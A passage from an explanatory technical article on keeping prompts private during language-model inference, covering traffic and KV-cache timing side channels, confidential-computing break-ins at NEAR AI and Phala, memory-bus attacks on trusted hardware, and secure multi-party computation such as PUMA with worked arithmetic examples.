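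Timing can also leak information. Many servers use speculative decoding, in which a fast method guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them together. Predictable text then arrives in larger bursts than unusual text. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (2026) reports tests of four such methods, in which an eavesdropper's accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%, compared with 2% for random guessing. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024), Carlini and Nasr combined packet times and sizes to infer the language and topic of conversations on the ChatGPT website.

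### Recognising one topic among many

McDonald and Bar Or wanted a method that would work even when a service sends several tokens per packet. They chose the legality of money laundering as their target topic, had a language model write 100 versions of the question, and sent each version 100 times to every model they tested. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the encrypted answers. They kept 20 of the 100 versions out of the training data, so their software had to recognise wordings it had not been trained on.

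They trained three kinds of classifier, a program that sorts examples into groups:

- LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors made by the earlier ones.
- An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence in order.
- BERT is a small language model, which they adapted to read packet sizes and times instead of words.

Whisper Leak evaluates the classifiers by precision, the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering, and recall, the share of money-laundering conversations that they flagged. Its main score summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 50% on this data because nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering.

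For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. Classifiers usually scored higher using sizes alone than using times alone. For Mistral Large, for example, the LSTM scored 100% with sizes and 64% with times. Amazon's Nova Lite leaked least, with a best score of 71%.

For an internet company watching all its customers, any one topic would make up a much smaller share of conversations. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated precision if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. For the same 17 models, they projected that a classifier could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, and half for eight of those models. With GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, about 99% of flagged conversations would be false alarms even if the classifier were set to find only a twentieth of the targets.

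The projections of 100% precision are fragile because the test contained too few unrelated conversations. If the test used a fifth of the Quora questions, or about 2,343, one false alarm would correspond to 4.27 in 10,000 conversations. With one target in those 10,000 conversations, a classifier that found half of the targets would find 0.5 on average. Its precision would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or about 10.5%, which matches the study's figure for four of the models. A single false alarm in the test therefore seems enough to lower the projection from 100% to 10.5%. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, also warns that the volume and variety of the test data limit these estimates.

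The unrelated questions covered many subjects, so a classifier might still confuse money laundering with a related subject such as tax fraud. But an eavesdropper could watch the same person for weeks, and repeated false alarms about one person are less likely than a single one. McDonald and Bar Or also collected 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o, and all three classifiers improved as they trained on more of them.

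### Padding, batching and injected packets

A provider can hide token lengths by padding each packet with meaningless text. It can also send tokens in batches, so that an eavesdropper sees only their combined length and fewer time intervals, or inject fake packets at random moments among the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three defences on GPT-4o mini, whose traffic stayed unusually easy to recognise. They recorded real padded traffic from Azure, but simulated batching and injection on traffic they had already recorded.

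| Repair | Cost | Best-known score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | A little extra data | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batches of five tokens | Text appears in small jumps | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Injected packets | Two to three times the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Random padding still leaks some information because it averages out over a long answer. Suppose a server adds between 0 and 16 bytes to each of 200 tokens. An eavesdropper can't tell the length of any one token, but knows that the padding averages 8 bytes per token, or about 1,600 bytes over the whole answer. The actual total will typically differ from this by only about 70 bytes, so the eavesdropper can still estimate the answer's length quite well. Padding also doesn't hide the timing of the packets.

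Batching worked better on most other models, where sending five or more tokens at a time removed most of the risk. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent an average of 4.4 tokens at a time and were among the 17 models that leaked most. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time, and at the realistic ratio nearly all the conversations flagged in its traffic would have been false alarms. Larger batches make users wait longer for each piece of text, and turning streaming off makes them wait for the whole answer.

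Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide much more. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), this more than doubles the bandwidth needed, and no system that puts efficiency first can eliminate the leak.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random text, and Mistral adds a similar one. The field is on by default in OpenAI's service for developers, but OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* explains that developers can switch it off to save bandwidth if they trust the network.

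Microsoft no longer considers the remaining risk on Azure practical. That may be right when an eavesdropper monitors a whole population, where real cases are rare. It is less reassuring for a person already under suspicion, because a conversation the eavesdropper flags is then much more likely to be a real case. Microsoft advises concerned users to avoid sensitive topics on untrusted networks, use a VPN, or choose a service without streaming.

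### Applications that undo the repair

A provider's padding protects only the provider's own connection. When another company builds a chatbot on the provider's model, that company's server receives the padded answer, removes the padding, and streams the text to the user over a new connection. Zhang and colleagues found that popular tools for building chatbots send this text one token at a time.

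The researchers trained a classifier to identify which of ten medical topics a conversation was about. It was right 73% of the time on traffic from OpenAI's API, which grouped about two tokens per packet, and 92% of the time on traffic from a chatbot built on an OpenAI model. Of the seven common types of deployment they examined, only the large vendors' own chatbots were thoroughly protected, with both batching and padding.

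Zhang and colleagues also tried to recover whole conversations. They collected traffic from the same application, looked for recordings that resembled the victim's, and had language models write and refine a likely conversation. On average they recovered about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. They counted a reconstruction as successful if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original, so a successful one could still contain errors in important details.

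Later research confirms that ordinary streaming still leaks information. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 conversations with ten models. Their classifiers used packet sizes and timing to identify the model with 97.7% accuracy and the category of the prompt, such as mathematics or code, with 76.7% accuracy. Random guessing among the six categories would be right about 17% of the time. Each category had only ten prompts, so real users' questions may be harder to classify. The researchers ran the models on their own server, so their results don't measure how well the 2025 fixes work.

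The researchers also recorded traffic from teams of AI agents working together and identified the kind of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. An eavesdropper could still recognise the tasks from only one agent's traffic.

### When a fast answer reveals someone else's prompt

Attackers who cannot watch the network can use another side channel. They only need to be customers of the same service and measure how quickly it responds to them.

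Before a model starts its answer, it calculates a set of intermediate numbers for every token in the prompt. Many prompts begin identically, for example because an application puts the same instructions before every question. Servers therefore store these numbers in a KV cache and reuse them when a new prompt starts with the same tokens. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured that answers started in 22% of the usual time on an NVIDIA A100 GPU when the server reused the cached numbers.

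If customers share the cache, an unexpectedly fast answer reveals that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker can test possible continuations and gradually reconstruct the prompt. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier attacks that needed between about 113 and 306 requests per token. At that rate, reconstructing a 50-token passage would take roughly 5,600 to 15,300 requests.

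Processors have long had similar timing leaks, and shielding a server's memory does not remove them all. *OTRO* (2026), for instance, proposes a fix for a leak that occurs on protected hardware during the step that splits prompts into tokens.

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues detected prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have since separated their caches by account or organisation. In late 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, using one account as the victim and another as the attacker, and found no cache sharing between accounts that used the providers directly.

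However, Fahey detected cache sharing at all three providers through OpenRouter's default mode. OpenRouter sent its users' requests under its own account, so the providers treated those users as one customer. Groq's replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, which made timing unnecessary. The sharing affected only 4.8% of the test requests at OpenAI. Users who supplied their own provider keys restored the separation. Fahey used random prompts and did not try to reconstruct real ones. OpenRouter acknowledged the report, but Fahey does not report a fix.

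### What it costs to separate the caches

With separate caches, a server has to repeat calculations that customers could have shared. Chu and colleagues found that this delayed the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% on one with 70 billion. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) measured a delay of about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load, and much longer delays on smaller models as the load rose.

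Giving each user a separate cache loses more reuse when different customers' prompts overlap more. In ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, Chu and colleagues found that 25% of the cached material was reusable between users and 7% within one user's conversations. In a collection of longer chats, 9% was reusable between users and 31% within one user's conversations. Separate caches preserve the reuse within each user's conversations, so a service with long chats would lose much less.

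Chu and colleagues propose sharing each piece of the cache only after software has judged it harmless. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) reports that this cut the extra delay on a very large model from about 50% to 12%. But if the software misjudges a piece, it may expose private text.

Addagada proposes sharing the common opening of prompts but adding a secret value for each customer at the point where the prompts diverge. This would keep an estimated 93% of the cache's benefit, although Addagada tested the defence only in simulation. The defence also relies on the shared opening containing nothing private.

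Yan and Zhang's system lets all customers share the cache but monitors for anyone who tries many continuations of the same sensitive text. It then delays that customer's answers so that they appear uncached, while the GPU still avoids the repeated work. In tests, three known attacks did little better than random guessing against it. But the first few attempts still get their normal timing, so the method protects a long, unpredictable secret better than one an attacker can guess in a few tries.

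## Confidential computing: the NEAR AI and Phala break-ins

Confidential computing aims to hide prompts even from the company that runs the server, which encrypting traffic and separating caches do not do. It runs the model in a trusted execution environment, where the hardware shields the memory from the machine's operator. NEAR AI and Phala both sell this service, and intruders got into both companies' systems in 2026. In two of the three incidents, the companies' own accounts indicate that the hardware protection worked and the intruder bypassed it.

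### From encrypted memory to a released key

A cloud provider usually divides a physical server into several virtual machines, controlled by a program called the hypervisor. The hypervisor can normally read all of their memory, so the provider's administrators can too. In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the processor encrypts the memory with a key that never leaves the chip and stops the hypervisor from altering the memory. The processor decrypts the data only inside the chip, where it can compute on it as usual. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

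A language model also needs a GPU, which is a separate device. If the CVM sent prompts to an ordinary GPU, the operator could read them on the way there or in the GPU's memory. To prevent this, NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the H100. The CVM and the GPU set up a shared key and encrypt everything that passes between them, and the GPU blocks outside access to its memory. The H100 does not encrypt that memory, but the memory chips sit in the same package as the processor, which makes them hard to tap.

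A customer cannot see any of this from outside, and a dishonest provider could simply claim to use it. Attestation, a statement signed by hardware about which software is running, gives the customer something to check. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write it as:

σ = Sign(sk, Hash(code), nonce)

Hash(code) is the measurement, a fingerprint the hardware calculates from the software as it loads. The nonce is a random number the customer chooses for this one request. The hardware signs both with sk, a secret key that it protects, to produce the signature σ. The customer verifies σ with the matching public key, which the chip's maker has certified. The hash will be different if the provider has changed even one line of the software, and the nonce will be wrong if the provider sends an old attestation from before the change.

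A typical session with a confidential model goes like this:

1. The CVM starts, and the processor measures the software that it loads.
2. The CVM checks the GPU's own attestation and sets up the encrypted connection to it.
3. The customer sends a nonce and receives a signed attestation.
4. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with the expected value.
5. If both are correct, it releases the secret. The owner of a private model sends the key that decrypts the weights, and a user sends a prompt that only this CVM can decrypt.

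The attestation also has to cover the public key that the CVM uses for its connections. Otherwise the operator could pass on a genuine attestation from one machine while connecting the customer to another. A key management service often checks the attestation and releases keys automatically, so the customer also depends on that service's rules.

### What the customer still has to trust

Duddu and He assume that everyone trusts the hardware manufacturer and accepts any attestation signed with its key. The customer must also trust the software inside the CVM. A correct measurement shows that the CVM is running the expected software, but that software may have a flaw.

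*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) excludes side channels, physical attacks, supply-chain tampering and denial of service from its threat model, and describes this as standard practice for confidential virtual machines. An eavesdropper can therefore still measure packets, as in Whisper Leak, and the operator can still switch the machine off.

When several people share a protected model, its answers can also leak secrets. One party might supply a confidential document that others ask questions about. The hardware keeps the operator from reading the document, but a cleverly worded question may get the model to repeat it. Duddu and He trained a model to resist such questions and added a second component that rewrites answers containing sensitive material. The model's performance on other tasks fell by less than six percentage points.

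### What the protection costs

Confidential mode slows a language model only a little. The GPU calculates at almost full speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data moving between the GPU and the CVM. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured an overhead of less than 7% for most typical queries on the H100, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. A large model spends more time calculating for each token that crosses the connection, so encryption takes up a smaller share of the total time.

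A 7% slowdown would reduce a server's output from 1,000 tokens a second to about 930. Yin is a founder of Phala, which stands to benefit from a low figure. NVIDIA advertises nearly the same throughput for its newer Blackwell GPUs with confidential mode on as with it off. Confidential mode may slow server startup more than it slows responses to prompts, because the whole weights file has to cross the encrypted connection.

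### NEAR AI: a flaw inside the protected environment

NEAR AI is the AI arm of the organisations around the NEAR blockchain. On 8 November 2026 an intruder used a remote code execution flaw in SGLang, the inference server discussed earlier, to run programs on one of NEAR AI's machines. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the intruder could have seen users' requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode. It does not say that the intruder copied any.

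SGLang ran inside the trusted execution environment and needed access to decrypted prompts. An intruder who controlled SGLang could read anything it could. Memory encryption would not have prevented this, because the processor decrypts data for any program running inside the environment with the right permissions.

Attestation would probably not have revealed the attack either. The processor measures software as it loads, but this kind of exploit changes what a program does while it runs. A customer who asked for an attestation during the break-in could have received a valid one for the correct version of SGLang. The measurement would have been useful if the flaw had already been public, because customers could have refused to use that version. NEAR AI reported the flaw to the SGLang project after the attack, which suggests the maintainers did not know about it.

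NEAR AI makes the same distinction in its report. Confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but it has never protected against flaws in the software inside. NEAR AI describes nothing that suggests the protection from the operator and the host failed. The distinction is fair, but a customer who pays for "confidential" requests may not expect flaws in the program that reads them to be excluded.

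The rest of the damage was outside the protected environment. From the inference server, the intruder reached a system behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already retired, and downloaded account details for about 100 users. The intruder also got into 18 AI agents on an old installation without hardware protection and retrieved chat histories, settings and logs. Two customers' API keys were in logs. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

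According to The Block, NEAR AI paused access to its cloud service during the investigation. It has replaced its credentials, fixed SGLang on all its servers, and promised to examine the inference software as rigorously as the protected environment around it. The network limits that Sysdig recommends for inference servers might have kept the intruder away from the old chat system.

### Phala in June: changing the machine from outside

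Phala rents out CVMs, so its customers supply the software and Phala manages the machines. On 31 May and 1 June 2026 an attacker used a flaw in Phala's management interface to change machines that belonged to other customers. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) explains that some functions found a CVM by its ID number and changed it without checking who owned it. LiteLLM had missing permission checks of the same kind.

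One of these functions sets the pre-launch script, a short program that runs inside the CVM with full administrator rights just before the customer's software starts. The owner can use it to prepare the machine, so the script has access to decrypted secrets. The attacker replaced it with a script that copied those secrets to an outside server. Saving the change restarted the CVM, which ran the new script immediately.

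The attacker tested the method on their own machines, used it on one customer's three CVMs, and then ran two automated rounds against lists of 170 and 165 identification numbers. The change succeeded about 130 times and affected roughly 100 different machines. The script read environment variables, keys derived for the applications, and passwords for the stores that held the customers' software. It also looked for cryptocurrency wallets and other files inside the containers, but could not reach them because it ran before the containers started.

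The encryption kept working throughout, and Phala reports that the hardware, the attestation system and its central keys were unaffected. Phala failed to enforce its own rule that only members of a customer's workspace could change that workspace's CVMs. The hardware cannot enforce this rule because it has no record of who owns a CVM.

In principle, the key release step could have stopped the theft. If the measurement includes the pre-launch script, changing the script changes the measurement, and a key service that accepts only measurements approved by the owner would not release the secrets. The script received them anyway, so evidently either the service did not require the owner's approval or the attacker could bypass that requirement. Phala also offers a version that keeps the rules for releasing keys on a blockchain. The faulty functions could not reach machines using that version,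 and none were affected.

The attacker collected some of the identification numbers from public attestation data and others from an old public list of applications. Phala never intended the numbers to work as passwords, but without the ownership check they did.

Phala says an AI coding assistant helped write the faulty function and chose the simpler of two ways to look up a machine, which had no ownership check. Ordinary tests did not catch the mistake because the function worked correctly for legitimate owners. Phala has added a test that blocks the release of any function that changes a CVM without checking ownership. A human programmer could easily have made the same mistake, and the earlier design allowed it by making the safe lookup optional.

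The first unauthorised change to a customer's machine came more than 17 hours before Phala fixed the flaw, and a customer noticed the attack before Phala did. The attacker sent only three to five requests a minute to stay below simple rate limits. Phala recorded every action but did not monitor the records as they came in. It plans to add alerts and, in the longer term, to limit where CVMs can send data. That limit could have stopped the script from sending out what it found.

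Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), published on 1 June, said the script "may have accessed" the decrypted variables. Five days later, the post-mortem described the secrets on the affected machines as exposed. Customers still have to revoke those secrets themselves.

### Phala in October: an advertised protection and a compromised server

The later break-in at Phala involved its own model service and happened before OpenRouter reportedly removed Phala. An attacker compromised a server that handled requests from OpenRouter for the model DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. ENTER.CO reports that the attacker also obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines.

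Phala's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026), the model's product page, advertises a GPU in a trusted execution environment, attestation, and a signed receipt for each request. It tells customers to use a verified client, a program that checks this evidence. The receipt can help show which machine and software handled a prompt, but, as with NEAR AI's attestations, a compromised program could still produce a correct receipt.

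ENTER.CO does not report how the attacker got in, so it is unclear whether the cause was another software flaw, a management mistake or a failure of the hardware protection. The attacker stole credentials from inside the virtual machines, so their contents did not stay confidential. But the attacker may not have defeated the memory encryption, because code running inside the machines could have read the credentials directly.

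The requests also passed through OpenRouter, which can normally read what it forwards, so the hardware protection covered only the last part of the route. The user would have had to rely on OpenRouter to check Phala's attestation, unless OpenRouter passed the evidence on to the user.

### Three attacks on the memory bus

Someone with physical access to a machine can attack its hardware directly. Three attacks published in autumn 2025 do this by placing a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory. All the data on that connection is encrypted, but to save time, the processor always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted bytes. An observer can therefore see when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out a secret key from the pattern.

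| Attack | Memory type | Protection it broke | Equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

WireTap and TEE.fail monitor the encrypted traffic. The cheaper Battering RAM interposer instead redirects some memory requests to a different address after the machine has passed its start-up checks. This lets the attacker capture encrypted data and put it back where the processor will decrypt it.

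WireTap and TEE.fail also extracted attestation keys. According to Phala (2025), whose network WireTap used as an example, a thief with such a key can forge attestations, so that a malicious program appears genuine, and use them to obtain encryption keys or fake proof that a calculation took place. TEE.fail showed that the problem extends to GPUs. With a forged attestation for the CVM, an operator could make a model appear to run under NVIDIA's confidential mode when it had no protection.

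Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind fall outside their products' threat models, which has been their consistent position. An attacker does need to reach a server and install equipment on it. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the company that owns the server, and that company already has the physical access the attack requires.

Guards at the customer's data centre are also less useful against this attack, because an attacker can buy a server of the same type, extract its attestation key at home, and use the key to present an unprotected machine as a protected one. The attack works if the customer's software accepts any genuine Intel signature without checking which machine produced it.

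On 30 September 2025, Phala announced that it would stop using SGX because of WireTap and move to TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode, which it described as hardened against physical attacks on the memory connection. Four weeks later, TEE.fail broke TDX by attacking that connection.

In its statement on TEE.fail, Phala (2025) argues that its customers were safe because its servers are in guarded data centres with cameras and biometric locks. It concedes that attestation shows what is running, "but not where it runs or who can touch it". Its proposed remedy, Proof-of-Cloud, links each server to a hardware number and accepts only listed processors in verified data centres. This would block a key from a server outside those data centres. It would not protect against the data centres' own staff, so customers would again have to trust them, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

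### Attacks and designs of 2026

In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that needs no physical access and is named after the Infinity Fabric that routes data inside AMD's processors. A server's start-up firmware configures part of this routing and is then supposed to lock the settings. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) explains that malicious firmware can leave them unlocked and prevent the processor from setting up its table of memory permissions. The processor still reports that the protection is active.

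The operator can then read and change a CVM's memory and forge its attestations. The researchers report that the attack succeeded every time. This attack damages AMD's position more than the physical attacks do, because AMD's threat model explicitly treats this firmware as untrusted. A cloud provider controls the firmware, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers even from a malicious provider.

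This time AMD could issue a fix. The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025. AMD's advisory lists firmware updates for two older generations of processor and also flags the Zen 5 chips on which the researchers confirmed the attack. Customers should therefore require a patched version when they check an attestation, instead of accepting any valid AMD signature.

Other researchers have looked for ways to put less of the model inside the protected environment. Huang and colleagues point out that a CVM with a full copy of the model for each customer would need far too much memory. In their system, Talaria, the CVM keeps the prompt and does the steps that don't involve weights. It sends the multiplications to an ordinary GPU, which holds the weights, and hides the prompt's numbers by adding random masks to them. This is easier than the masked multiplication described at the beginning,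 where both numbers were secret, because the GPU already knows the weights:

(E + M)W = EW + MW

Here E stands for the prompt's numbers, M for the masks and W for the weights. To get EW, the CVM has to subtract MW without having access to W. It sends the GPU some base masks in advance and stores the products of those masks and W. For each new token, it mixes the base masks in secret proportions to make M, then mixes the stored products in the same proportions to get MW.

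Suppose the prompt's numbers are 5 and 3 and the weights are 4 and 1, so the correct result is 23. The base mask is 1 and 2, and the GPU returns its product with the weights, which is 6. The CVM secretly multiplies the base mask by 10, adds it to the prompt's numbers, and sends the GPU 15 and 23. The GPU returns 83, and the CVM subtracts 10 × 6 to get 23. In tests, an attack reconstructed more than 97.5% of the tokens from unprotected numbers, but 1.34% on average from Talaria's masked numbers.

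However, the GPU's operator can still learn something about the prompt without finding the secret 10. The operator knows the base mask, and therefore knows that the second number's mask is always twice the first's. Doubling the first masked number and subtracting the second gives 7, the same result as doing this with the original 5 and 3.

A real model has thousands of numbers per token and would use many base masks, but Talaria must use fewer base masks than numbers to hide the weights from the customer. Some combinations of the prompt's numbers will therefore always be visible. Adding base masks would hide more of the prompt but reveal more about the weights. Huang and colleagues' privacy argument depends on the masks being random in every direction, and this construction does not seem to make them so. The attacks they tried reconstructed the text at a low rate, but another attack might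 make better use of the visible combinations.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes attacks on related designs that keep part of a model in a trusted execution environment and rely on noise calculated in advance. Precomputing the noise saves time, but any fixed relationship between the noise masks may help an attacker remove them. Keeping the whole model inside the environment avoids this problem but puts more software there that could contain a flaw.

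### Apple's smaller and more open target

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system. Apple says the servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging, and can export only a fixed set of operating data. They delete each request after answering it and discard the keys to their temporary storage when they restart.

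A smaller system gives an intruder fewer flaws to find and fewer tools to use once inside. The restriction on logs is particularly relevant to NEAR AI, whose logs contained customers' API keys. Private Cloud Compute can be this narrow because Apple chooses the models and the tasks. A general inference server such as SGLang has to support many models, chips and features, and each adds code.

Apple also publishes the software for every production release and records the software's measurements in a public log whose existing entries it cannot change. A user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Apple would therefore have to publish any version that stored prompts, or devices would not send it requests. Researchers can run the software on a Mac to look for flaws, and Apple pays for those they report.

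NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and configuration of its confidential service too, but this did not prevent the attack on SGLang. Publication lets outsiders look for flaws, but the first person to find one may be an attacker. It is better at preventing a provider from secretly changing the software, provided that the user's device checks the software every time, as Apple's devices do automatically.

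Apple also takes some precautions against physical attacks and targeted break-ins. It photographs the servers' components in high resolution during manufacture and seals each machine with a switch that detects opening. Requests travel through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's internet address from Apple. An intruder who controlled one server would therefore struggle to direct a particular person's requests to it.

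Apple's users still have to trust a single company with more than NEAR AI's customers do. Apple designs the chips, certifies their attestation keys, writes the software and operates the servers, while NEAR AI's customers get their hardware guarantees from a different company than the one that runs the service.

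## Secure multi-party computation: PUMA and its successors

Confidential computing requires customers to trust the chip maker and anyone who can physically reach the server. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) can hide prompts and weights without special hardware. The customer splits the prompt into random-looking pieces and sends them to servers at different organisations, which compute the answer together. The organisations can read the prompt only if enough of them combine their pieces. The main drawback is speed. PUMA, a well-known MPC system, took more than three minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model, while ordinary inference takes a fraction of a second.

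### Multiplying numbers that nobody can see

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces, called shares, that reveal it only to someone who has enough of them. In the simplest version, additive secret sharing, the shares add up to the number. The arithmetic uses a finite ring, a limited set of whole numbers that wraps round like the hours on a clock. Real systems often wrap at 2⁶⁴, but an example that wraps at 100 is easier to follow.

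Suppose a model's owner wants to split the weight 7 between two servers. The owner picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 62, for server A and gives server B 45. The shares add up to 107, which wraps round to 7. Each server's operator knows only one share, which fits every weight from 0 to 99 equally well.

The servers can add shared numbers without contacting each other. If a customer shares the prompt value 5 as 81 and 24, server A adds 62 and 81 to get 43 after wrapping, and server B adds 45 and 24 to get 69. These results add up to 112, which wraps round to 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

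Multiplication is harder, because 7 × 5 is now (62 + 45) × (81 + 24). This includes 62 × 24 and 45 × 81, and neither server has both factors of either product. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product, c. The servers hold shares of all three but don't know their values. In this example w is the weight and x is the prompt value:

| Number | Value | Server A's share | Server B's share |
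|---|---|---|---|
| w | 7 | 62 | 45 |
| x | 5 | 81 | 24 |
| a | 3 | 20 | 83 |
| b | 4 | 57 | 47 |
| c | 12 | 90 | 22 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of w, and its share of b from its share of x. Server A gets 42 and 24, and server B gets 62 and 77.
2. The servers exchange these results and add them up, which reveals d = w − a = 4 and e = x − b = 1.
3. Each server calculates its share of c + db + ea, and server A also adds de.

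Server A gets 90 + 4 × 57 + 1 × 20 + 4 × 1 = 342, or 42 after wrapping. Server B gets 22 + 4 × 47 + 1 × 83 = 293, or 93. These are shares of 35, since 42 + 93 = 135. The method works because w is a + d and x is b + e:

wx = (a + d)(b + e) = c + db + ea + de = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35

Both operators see d and e but learn nothing about w or x from them. The value d = 4 fits a weight of 7 if a is 3 and a weight of 50 if a is 46. Since a is random and neither operator knows it, every weight remains equally likely. In the same way, b hides x.

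This protection lasts for only one multiplication. If the servers used the same a to hide a weight of 9, they would reveal 6, and anyone could subtract the earlier 4 and see that the two weights differ by 2. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) forbids reusing masks for this reason. Talaria's related masks have a similar weakness.

The triples don't depend on the prompt, so the servers can get them in advance, either from a trusted dealer or by running a separate cryptographic protocol together. *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026) describes making the triples as the main overhead of this type of MPC. The same procedure works on whole matrices if a, b and c are random matrices. Each server then does about three times as many multiplications as an ordinary computation needs.

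### PUMA's three servers

PUMA avoids triples by adding a third server. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu et al., 2025) describes a service in which the model's owner splits the weights into shares once and the customer splits each prompt the same way. The three servers compute on the shares and return shares of the answer, which the customer adds up. The servers' operators know the model's architecture but not its weights.

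Each number x has three shares, and each server holds two of them. Server 0 has x₀ and x₁, server 1 has x₁ and x₂, and server 2 has x₂ and x₀. In this arrangement, called replicated secret sharing, every server is one share short, but any two servers have the full set. The product of two shared numbers, x and y, is the sum of nine smaller products, and for each of these at least one server holds both factors. Server 0, for example, calculates:

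z₀ = x₀y₀ + x₁y₀ + x₀y₁

The other servers do the same with their own shares, and the three results add up to xy. Each server then adds a random number to its result to hide it, and sends the sum to a neighbour, so that every server again holds two shares. The random numbers add up to zero, so they don't change the total.

Most numbers in a language model are fractions, but the ring contains only whole numbers. PUMA multiplies each fraction by 2¹⁸ and rounds it, so 1.5 becomes 393,216. When the servers multiply two such numbers, the result contains the factor 2¹⁸ twice. They remove one with an extra step called truncation.

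Transformers, the design behind most language models, also need functions that additions and multiplications can't compute exactly. PUMA approximates them:

- GeLU is a curve that the model applies to individual values between matrix products. It is almost 0 for large negative numbers and almost x for large positive ones. PUMA uses 0 below −4, x above 3, and two polynomials in between that meet at −1.95. The mean error is below 0.003.
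- Softmax turns a list of scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, using the exponential function. PUMA subtracts the largest score first, so that every exponent is negative. It then replaces eˣ with 0 below −14 and with (1 + x/32)³² elsewhere, which takes only five squarings. For x = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368.
- Layer normalisation brings a list of values to a standard average and spread, which involves dividing by a square root. PUMA calculates one inverse square root for the whole list and multiplies every value by it.

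The servers evaluate both GeLU polynomials for every hidden value and multiply each piece of the curve by a secret-shared 0 or 1, which keeps the right piece without revealing which it was. Choosing a piece openly would reveal roughly how large the value is.

### Why comparisons cost more than matrix products

Matrix products take most of the time on an ordinary GPU, but in MPC they need relatively little communication, because each server can add up thousands of products before it sends anything. For example, passing eight tokens through a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes about 134 million multiplications but produces only 32,768 results. At eight bytes per result, each server sends about 262 kilobytes, plus whatever truncation requires.

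GeLU needs far more communication for each value. The servers have to find out whether a shared number is below −4, but they can't tell from their individual shares, which look random. So they have to work on shared bits, where each carry depends on the bits below it. This takes several rounds of messages, each delayed by the network. Tang and colleagues measured a delay of almost 35 milliseconds between Southern California and Seattle, so 100 consecutive rounds would take almost 3.5 seconds even if the messages were tiny.

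In PUMA's tests, applying GeLU to 131,072 values took 54.5 megabytes of communication, or about 416 bytes per value. For a matrix product, the three servers together send 24 bytes per output value before truncation. Dong and colleagues therefore concentrated on functions such as GeLU and softmax. They reduced communication by an average of 20% for GeLU and 76% for softmax, compared with the software framework on which they built PUMA.

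As researchers speed up these functions, matrix products account for more of the running time. Tang and colleagues found that layers made up of matrix products and similar operations took 36% to 52% of the running time in three models, not counting preparation. The functions still take longer than matrix products in many systems, but by a smaller margin than when PUMA appeared in 2023.

### One token in 200 seconds

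Dong and colleagues tested PUMA on LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. They used three Alibaba Cloud servers, each with 128 virtual processors, a terabyte of memory and no GPUs. The network had a bandwidth of 20 gigabits a second and a round-trip time of 0.15 milliseconds.

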